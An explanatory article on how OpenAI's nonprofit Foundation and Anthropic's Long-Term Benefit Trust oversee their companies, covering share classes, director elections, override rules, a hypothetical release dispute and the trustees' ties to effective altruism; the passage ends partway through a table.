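# Can people with no financial stake be trusted to steer a frontier AI developer?

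## Why would an AI company give control to people who cannot profit from it?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both raise money from investors who expect a return, but both have given a controlling say to a body whose job is to protect a public purpose. At OpenAI this is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees that elects a majority of the company's board. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call people in such positions mission guardians, because they can put the company's stated purpose above its investors' returns.

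Anthropic wants its trustees to be disinterested, which here means only that they have no financial interest in the company's success. In January 2026 it said that they have none. They can still have strong opinions, friends at the company or reputations that depend on it. OpenAI has applied the same idea more loosely, through rules about who may vote on what.

### What directors do, and for whom

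A corporation's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires the staff and runs the business. Each director owes a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary American company, directors owe that duty to the shareholders. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it pointed out that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Lawyers still argue about whether directors may favour customers or the general public at the shareholders' expense, but either way the shareholders can vote out a director who does.

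Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, because a director on a fixed fee, unlike a shareholder, gains little when the company does well and loses little when it does badly. A director who owns 0.1% of a company worth $10 billion loses $1 million if a bad decision cuts its value by a tenth, and so has a personal reason to prepare for board meetings.

### Three legal forms

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed this arrangement by means of three legal forms: the nonprofit parent, the public benefit corporation and the purpose trust.

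A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the charity's purposes, and usually only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. A nonprofit can still control a business. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation also received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI presents this stake as a merit because the charity grows richer as the company does. The stake also gives the nonprofit a very large financial interest in the company, even where individual members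 of its board have none.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

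The PBC form imposes a looser obligation than the two companies' descriptions suggest. OpenAI writes that a PBC must advance its mission, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, states that the company must balance the three interests. Directors must weigh the public benefit, but courts will not second-guess the balance they strike if they acted with care and without a conflict of interest, and the public cannot sue them for striking it badly. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate." It gives directors some protection from shareholder lawsuits if they hold back a risky product, but does not require them to hold it back.

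Anthropic added a purpose trust for this reason. In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property for named beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who gave it. The beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee neglects the property. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how this works at Anthropic. All three were the company's outside lawyers when it designed the Trust. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors. The company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

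Class T shares have no economic rights, according to the 2026 filing, so the trustees vote for directors but collect no dividends. In 2023, Anthropic called this "a different kind of stockholder." The trustees generally cannot vote on other matters. Once the shares are listed, the Founder LLC, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, will have 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

### The founders' reasons

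OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledged donations. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that researchers without financial obligations could focus better on doing good, and that the aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders." The nonprofit had no owners, so there was not yet anyone to exclude from control.

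By March 2019, OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors in this "capped-profit" company could receive at most 100 times their original investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and Kahn (2019) contrasted the deal with the laboratory's founding promise in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

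Once there were investors, the founders had to decide who would settle disputes between investors' interests and the mission. Under the rules in OpenAI (2019), only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. All investors and employees signed a statement that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

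This is a recusal rule, like the one that keeps a judge out of a relative's case, and such rules work only if somebody notices the conflict. The conflict is obvious in a vote on payouts, but a vote on whether to release a product in March or in June may look routine, even though a good deal of money and some risk to the public could depend on it.

Anthropic's co-founders based their reasoning on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a town that buys nothing from it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs they bear, but the general public cannot. It concluded that the larger the externalities, the worse a board that answers only to shareholders will serve everyone else. The company expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, including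 national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as large benefits to health and safety.

Israel told Time that a company earns more if it releases the best model early, but that the longer its researchers test a model, the more confident they can be that it is safe. To take invented numbers, suppose three more months of testing would cost the company $2 billion in profit and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth it. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion in compensation before going bankrupt, the delay would cost shareholders $2 billion and save them only an expected $0.5 billion. A director with 0.1% of the shares would then be $1.5 million worse off, on average, for making the right decision. Investors would suffer from the accident too, but each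 would bear only a tiny part of the damage while keeping the full gain on their shares.

Taking away the director's shares removes that $1.5 million penalty but gives the director no reason to choose the delay, since neither choice now affects their finances. To provide one, the founders relied on the written purpose and the character of the people they picked. Anthropic also placed the people with no financial stake one step away from the decision. They are trustees who choose most of the directors, and the directors decide whether to launch.

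An older answer to externalities is to leave them to the government. If the law made AI companies pay for all the harm they caused, a board that cared only about profit would choose the delay in the example on its own. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue profit alone. Anthropic replied that AI is advancing faster than the laws and customs that restrain other dangerous industries. The case for guardians is therefore strongest while regulation is weak.

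*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that explains why shareholders who care about the public often fail to protect it. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because he plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who see this coming adopt the polluting strategy themselves, so that nobody can outbid them. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. One of the protections they suggest to a founder is an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic built. Their theory concerns companies with many small shareholders, so it will fit Anthropic better after its listing than it did in 2023.

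Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success agree in most daily decisions, and that it needs money from its products to do safety research on the most advanced models. It expected the Trust's trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range questions. A company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders have no easy way to check how often the two aims agree. Anthropic now tells prospective investors that they may sometimes conflict. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

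### The stake and the philosophy

Much of the argument about these guardians concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. It grew up around Oxford University and Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Its members try to count everyone's interests equally and compare causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives therefore counts the same as saving a thousand for certain. At first they focused mostly on global poverty and animal welfare. Many later accepted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because people not yet born matter as much as those alive now and may greatly outnumber them. On that view, even a small chance that AI could escape human control and end human history outweighs almost any other problem,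 so effective altruists were funding research on AI risk well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Outsiders distrust this calculation partly because it depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

Critics of the guardians tend to conflate two charges, one of which is that the guardians have no financial stake. Fried and Reiter make this charge without referring to philosophy. They argue that guardians do not answer to investors and have no incentives that align their interests with the investors', so they may harm the company and even defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter's leading example is the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, where effective altruism played no part.

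The other charge is that these people share a philosophy poorly suited to the job. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, made this charge after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. His Khosla Ventures opinion piece, *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and complained that directors with fancy titles did not understand how new companies work. He had money at stake himself, though that is no reason to dismiss his argument. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described effective altruists as cut off from practical expertise and counted three of OpenAI's six directors as having deep ties to the movement. OpenAI had told a journalist two months earlier that none of its directors was an effective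 altruist. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly describes Anthropic's first five trustees as largely aligned with the movement.

The charges call for different remedies. If the problem is the guardians' philosophy, a company can appoint retired judges and generals and keep the rule against a financial stake. If the problem is the missing stake, the judges and generals will have it too, and the company would need to pay its guardians in shares or let investors dismiss them. A person can also have both the philosophy and a stake. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has put millions of dollars into both EA charities and AI companies. After the events at OpenAI, he told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes of this kind.

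People who say they do not trust a board may mean different things. They may doubt that its members are competent, meaning that they understand the technology and the business well enough to judge when and how to step in. This was much of Khosla's complaint. They may doubt that the members are loyal to the mission and would still put it first when staff, founders and investors all want something else. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique of guardians, that they will do too little. Or they may object that the members are not answerable, because nobody outside can make them explain a decision or remove them for a bad one.

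A board can pass one of these tests and fail another. Able and devoted board members who answer to no one are still a risk if they are wrong. Making them answer to investors would fix that, but it would also hand power back to the people whose interests they are there to restrain. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI directors had voted to dismiss Altman, looked outside the company for a solution. In an article that Time quoted in 2024, they wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits, even with the best intentions, and that governments must play an active part.

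## What powers do these bodies hold today?

Anthropic's current rules took effect in November 2026, when it became the first frontier AI developer to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time. The two sales totaled nearly $120 billion, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion and that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

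Anthropic's investors did not get the control that investments of this size usually buy, because the company had divided its stock into five classes and attached the deciding votes to two single shares that it did not offer for sale.

### The five classes of share

Only Class A and Class N shares carry economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits. Class A shares are the ordinary shares, with one vote each, and the only class the public can buy. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Their holders are mostly Anthropic's business partners. Zinner reports that after the sale Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company's stock and Google about 13.4%, all in shares without a general vote. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, and so gains a general vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

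These partners still have some leverage. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts specify when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used such a contract to pressure Anthropic.

Class F, T and E shares carry votes but no economic rights. The one Class F share gives the Founder LLC 50.1% of the general vote, and the one Class T share gives the Trust the power to elect and remove most of the directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which they can vote only on "certain limited matters", according to the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October.

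The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the company sells. If there were 499 Class A votes, the Class F share would count for 501. If Anthropic issued another 499 Class A shares, it would count for 1,002.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also points out that a co-founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. Each has pledged to give away 80%. In principle, the founders could come to resemble the trustees, with a lot of power and little money at stake, but they are far from that now. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million Class A shares for each of them after the sale, worth close to $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who gave away 80% of that would still have about $4 billion.

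### Who elects the directors

The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the general shareholder vote fills the other three. Since the Class F share carries more than half of the general vote, the founders can fill all three whenever they agree. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote."

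The Trust has had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors since February 2026. In 2023 it elected one of five. Zinner reports that the election of one of the four needs an additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the company's management, the Trust can be sure of only three seats, which is not a majority. If the approval is a formality, the Trust's majority is as secure as Anthropic describes it.

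### When the founders disagree, and when they leave

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the 50.1%. Any four founders therefore control that decision, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need only two of the other five to form a majority. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus.

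If the founders cannot reach a majority, the LLC splits its vote in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, provided enough of them have voted. Suppose three founders favour a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains. If she receives 70% of the Class A votes, the LLC also gives her 70% of its 50.1% of the vote, and she wins. In effect, the Class A shareholders, including the founders, decide the outcome. Seven members voting yes or no always produce a simple majority, so this rule matters mainly when a founder abstains or has left. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed together since they founded the company, and there has been little occasion to test the rule.

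The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, the process of removing the Class F share begins. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, which would make the whole process last about eighteen months. Dissolving the LLC can end the arrangement too.

Class A shareholders alone would then elect the other three directors, while the Trust would keep its four, since the Class T share has no expiry date. Directors would also move to three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as an old defence against hostile takeovers, which most large American companies have given up because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

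The Trust already elects a majority of the board, so *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) slightly overstates the founders' current power when it describes rule by the founders for an indefinite period, then by the Trust once enough of them have gone. But the founders, not the trustees, run the company day to day, and two of them sit on the board that is supposed to supervise them.

### What the Trust can do with its share

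The trustees choose directors and give advice. They do not set the company's strategy, manage its operations or vote on whether to release a model. They also cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic, as a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in late 2023. The spokesperson added that this would still be true once the Trust elected most of the board. NDTV Profit found nothing in the 2026 filing that gives the trustees direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

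The directors can dismiss the chief executive, as the directors of any company can. The trustees can therefore bring about his departure indirectly, by electing directors who are willing to dismiss him, but they cannot be sure that those directors will do it. Each director must decide for herself how to strike the balance that the PBC form requires, and she may go against the wishes of the trustees who elected her, even though she knows they can remove her.

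The distance was at least partly deliberate. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim and that the founders did not want their company to fall apart. She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, presumes that the notice exists so that the trustees can act through their directors before it is too late.

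The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before they appoint anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so she can help choose directors and hears early about new trustees. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off the committee, but Nasdaq makes an exception for a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust controls most of its board.

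One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If the four sitting trustees choose directors by majority vote, a two-to-two split would leave the Trust unable to elect or remove a director.

### Who can overrule the Trust

An override clause lets a large majority of shareholders remove or dissolve a body of mission guardians. Some authors call it a kill switch. Based on Anthropic's early disclosures about the Trust, stockholders appeared able to overrule, modify or abolish it, but the company did not publish the details. Three later accounts describe the rule differently.

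Fried and Reiter write of a supermajority of stockholders, meaning well over half the votes. loops looked for a supermajority clause in the charter in force in early October 2026 and did not find one. The closest provision covered converting Class T shares into ordinary ones, and conversion required the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the registration statement and concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

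These accounts can be reconciled because loops was describing the charter from before the listing, while Mowshowitz was reading about the rules that would follow it. Class E shares, which give employees a vote on a few matters, arrived only with the new rules. One likely use for them is a vote on the Trust, though this is an inference. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's possible end. KSL reports that the filing contains rules for what happens if the Class T stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

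An override therefore very probably exists, and the founders and employees together can probably use it. The percentage each group must reach is unsettled, as is whether public shareholders must also agree.

The missing details matter because a rule accurately described as requiring a supermajority of stockholders could be either a low or a high barrier for the founders. Each of the seven founders has about 1.6% of the total vote through personal Class A shares. Together they have about 11.2%, which brings their total to 61.3% when added to the LLC's 50.1%. If an override took 75% of all general votes, they would need another 13.7 points, or roughly a third of the 38.7 points that other people hold. If it took 75% of the Class A shares, counted separately, the founders would start with about 22% and need around two-thirds of everyone else's shares.

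Who can use the override matters as much as the percentage required. Amazon and Google now have no general vote with their Class N shares, which weakens the earlier worry that they and other big investors would abolish the Trust if it cost them money. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the Trust are Anthropic's leaders and employees, whose decisions the Trust exists to check.

Three of the agreements that would settle these questions were not public on 7 October 2026, according to loops. They were:

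- the trust agreement, which would show how anyone can change or end the Trust;
- the voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party and which could oblige it to elect particular directors;
- the investors' rights agreement, which probably gave certain powers to the director whom the preferred shareholders elected before the listing.

loops thought that the listing might bring the first two into the open, and argued that Anthropic should have published them without waiting for it. A company whose stated purpose is the benefit of humanity has little reason to keep humanity from knowing who controls it. There may be commercial reasons to keep an agreement with investors private, but it is hard to think of one that would cover the rules for abolishing the Trust.

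### Is the Trust powerless?

Some critics argued that the Trust might be powerless, since Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. If stockholders can abolish the Trust whenever they object to its decisions, the trustees can use their power only in ways the stockholders accept.

One version of the worry, that the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust in court might be a loophole, has turned out to be weak. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* initially raised it, but an independent person then told the author that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its own rules. The author had not verified this, though it agrees with Morley and colleagues' account of purpose trusts.

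The rest of the criticism has some force, but the Trust's position has strengthened since 2023. It now elects four directors instead of one. The charter that loops examined did not let shareholders convert the Class T share without the Trust's consent. An override would also take time, since the founders would have to organise a vote and persuade many people, and the directors' decision would stand in the meantime. In a listed company, the attempt would probably become public. Founders who have told investors, staff and governments that the Trust protects the mission would find it embarrassing to abolish it over a safety dispute.

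But embarrassment is a weak safeguard if the founders sincerely believe that the trustees are wrong. It also doesn't help if the Trust leaves its powers unused. The same LessWrong post criticized the trustees for not filling a director's seat, and in October 2026 loops made the same criticism about a different seat. A director the Trust had elected resigned in May, and the seat was still empty five months later. Mowshowitz also doubts the Trust because he thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

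### A dispute over a release

To see how these powers interact, suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on Monday. The directors the Trust elected have seen worrying test results and want three more months of testing. The founders think the risk is small and that a competitor will launch first if Anthropic waits.

Directors decide such questions without a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% does not help them at this stage. If all four Trust seats are filled and those directors agree, they win four votes to three and the company has to delay. If Dario Amodei refused to carry out the decision, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive.

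The founders' easiest response would be to persuade one of the four directors opposed to release. They know the model far better than any outside director and control most of the information that reaches the board. If one director changed sides, the vote would be four to three for release. The trustees could then replace that director, but they would first have to learn of the change, agree among themselves and find a candidate. Monday might have passed by then, and a company cannot easily recall a model that millions of people have used. If that director held the one seat that needs an additional approval to fill, whoever gives that approval could keep it empty.

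The founders could not remove a Trust-elected director themselves. They could replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but those three already side with them. Their remaining option is the override. If the founders and enough employees voted together, they could take away the Trust's power over the board and then fill the board's seats with people who favour the release. This might take weeks or months, so it would be a poor way to win an argument about one launch. It would work better as a threat, because a trustee who expects the founders to win eventually may decide that this model is not worth the fight.

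A vacant seat would change the outcome without anyone making a threat. On 7 October 2026 the board had three directors from the Trust and three others, who would have split evenly on the motion to delay. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei would have voted against the delay as a director and then broken the tie as chief executive, and the model would have been released on Monday.

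That tie-breaking rule was in the old charter, and the new one may not have kept it. Without it, a tied motion fails. If management can launch a model on its own authority, a tied vote on a motion to delay lets the launch go ahead. The same three directors could block a launch only if it needs the board's approval, because a tie would then defeat the motion to approve it.

Their three votes would not be enough to dismiss Amodei either. He could not break the tie because he would have an obvious conflict of interest, but three votes out of six are not a majority. An empty seat therefore weakens the Trust by more than the loss of one vote in seven would suggest, because it turns a majority into a tie. The trustees can usually fix this themselves by electing someone to the seat.

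### OpenAI since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation alone holds powers that Anthropic divides between the Trust and the shareholders. It can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, and this power comes from special governance rights rather than the size of its shareholding. Investors in OpenAI Group have no board seats to fill.

The Foundation also has a direct veto, which Anthropic's trustees lack. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer before release, or stop the release altogether. OpenAI accepted this arrangement in October 2025 in its dealings with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the company could reorganise. In the invented dispute over Monday's launch, the committee could order a halt without getting four votes on the company's board or electing or removing anyone.

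CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that OpenAI Group's charter also requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors must balance the two even on these issues. So an OpenAI Group director who voted for an early launch because a delay would cost too much would be breaking the charter, while an Anthropic director could give that as one reason among several. The difference shrinks in practice if directors can describe a commercial choice as unrelated to safety, for example by presenting a cut in testing from six weeks to four as a scheduling decision.

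On paper, the Foundation is therefore the stronger of the two bodies. Its weakness is that most of its directors have also sat on the board it oversees. When OpenAI reorganised, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also on the board of OpenAI Group, so the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. Altman, the chief executive, sat on both boards and so had a vote on who would supervise him.

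Only the chair of the Safety and Security Committee sat on the Foundation's board without also sitting on the company's. The chair could attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so the committee had a member who heard what management told the directors but took no part in their decisions. The committee still belongs to the Foundation, and a board can normally change the membership of its own committees. If the committee blocked an important release, its members would have to face colleagues who had approved the launch as directors of the company.

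OpenAI called off a planned release in late September 2026 because of security concerns. CNA attributes that decision to the company and does not mention the committee. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the committee's veto works when management wants to go ahead.

The Foundation's shareholding creates a different problem. At the stake's October 2025 value, a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. A director with no shares would lose nothing personally, but the charity would have that much less to spend on its other work, and a conscientious director might well count that as a reason to launch.

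Anthropic keeps its charitable shareholding separate from the power to elect directors. According to Lichtenberg, it put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Those shares carry no general vote, and the Class T share that elects directors earns nothing, so allowing a launch does not enrich an endowment of the trustees' own.

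| | Anthropic: the Trust | OpenAI: the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to an additional approval. The founders' 50.1% decides the other three seats when they agree. | Appoints every director of OpenAI Group. |
| **Removal** | Can remove the directors it elects. Cannot dismiss the chief executive, though the board can. | Can remove any director of OpenAI Group at any time. The company's board can dismiss the chief executive. |
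| **Veto over a release** | None of its own. Depends on a majority of the board. | The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. |
| **Override** | Probably the founders and employees together. The exact vote is unsettled. | The Foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. |
| **Financial interest** | The Class T share has no economic rights, and Anthropic states that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. | The Foundation held 26% in October 2025, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares. |

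## Who has been chosen, and by whom?

Judging by members' public biographies, no academic philosopher has sat on OpenAI's board or Anthropic's Trust. Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023, has a master's degree in philosophy from Oxford but made his career as an entrepreneur and investor. Anthropic employs a few philosophers, including Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, but they are not trustees.

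In the phrase "philosophers and effective altruists", the "effective altruists" part is more accurate. It described most of Anthropic's first trustees and a third of OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it describes few of their replacements.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Six people sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman. In describing its structure at the time, OpenAI stated that the outside directors held no equity and that Altman had only a small indirect interest, through an investment fund. Semafor reported the ties to effective altruism shown in this table.

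| Director | Profession | Equity in OpenAI | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None directly | None reported |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Yes, as an employee | None reported |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes, as an employee | Broadly sympathetic views on AI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | None | Worked with a major donor to the movement and sat on the board of his company |
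| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank | None | Had worked for the same donor's fund and several linked organisations |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND researcher | None | Sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities |

The donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave money through a fund then called Open Philanthropy. Semafor counted D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as having deep ties to the movement, but two out of six seems a fairer count than three, because the evidence for D'Angelo is thin. He knew Moskovitz from Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and had voiced similar worries about AI, but many AI researchers with no link to the movement share those worries. Toner and McCauley had held posts in the movement's organisations, and both sat on the board of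 one of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

OpenAI denied that any of its directors was an effective altruist and said that their dealings with the movement were mostly about AI safety. The denial may accurately reflect what the directors called themselves, since many people who work for effective altruist organisations decline the label. But OpenAI's description of McCauley was at best incomplete, because William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to found the movement, had named her among its "senior figures", and she helped to govern one of its central charities.

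The movement's share of the board had grown that year, though no one from it had joined. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left, and the board did not replace them, so Toner and McCauley went from being two of nine directors to two of six.

### OpenAI's board since then

Most of the board changed after Altman's return, and D'Angelo was the only outside director to stay. By the end of November 2025, after the OpenAI Foundation had taken its present form and the economist Larry Summers had resigned, its board had eight members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired it. The others were:

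- Altman and D'Angelo;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who used to run the Gates Foundation;
- Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor;
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

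None of the eight is known to have worked for an effective-altruist organisation. D'Angelo's acquaintance with Moskovitz is the only link from the 2023 list that remains.

### Anthropic's nine trustees

Nine people have served on the Trust since Anthropic introduced the founding five in September 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the company's reasons for the first two departures. Anthropic (2026) announced the next two departures in January. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees in office that October.

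| Trustee | Post when appointed | Time on the Trust | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety laboratory | 2023 to April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
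| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 | |
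| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 | To become an executive at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics at Harvard | Since October 2026 | |

Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June, a month earlier than Kahn does. Cuéllar had planned to lead two programmes at Stanford after leaving Carnegie in July. He instead became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer on 4 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* (2026).

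The fifth seat was still empty at the time of the share sale, and Anthropic's *Announcements* show no new trustee between the filing of 26 October and 10 November. The Trust has rarely been full. It lost its fifth member after about three months, had only three members from April 2024 to June 2025, and does not appear to have had five since, except perhaps briefly when Cuéllar replaced Bahl and Robinson.

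### How many have ties to effective altruism?

The number of trustees with ties to the effective altruism movement depends on how ties are defined. A strict count, limited to people who have worked for or advised organisations at the movement's centre, includes four of the first five trustees. Robinson became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was a trustee. Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and guides much of the movement's giving. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on AI, and Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers developed many of the arguments about threats to human survival.

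A loose count also includes people whose organisations the movement has funded or recommended. This adds Bahl, because GiveWell has recommended and funded Evidence Action's work, and brings the total to five out of five.

By October 2026 the strict count had fallen to one of the four trustees, Shah. The loose count also included Fontaine, because Open Philanthropy had given grants for AI work to the think tank he runs. Those grants are weak evidence of what Fontaine himself believes, since Open Philanthropy paid for AI research at many policy institutes.

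| | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
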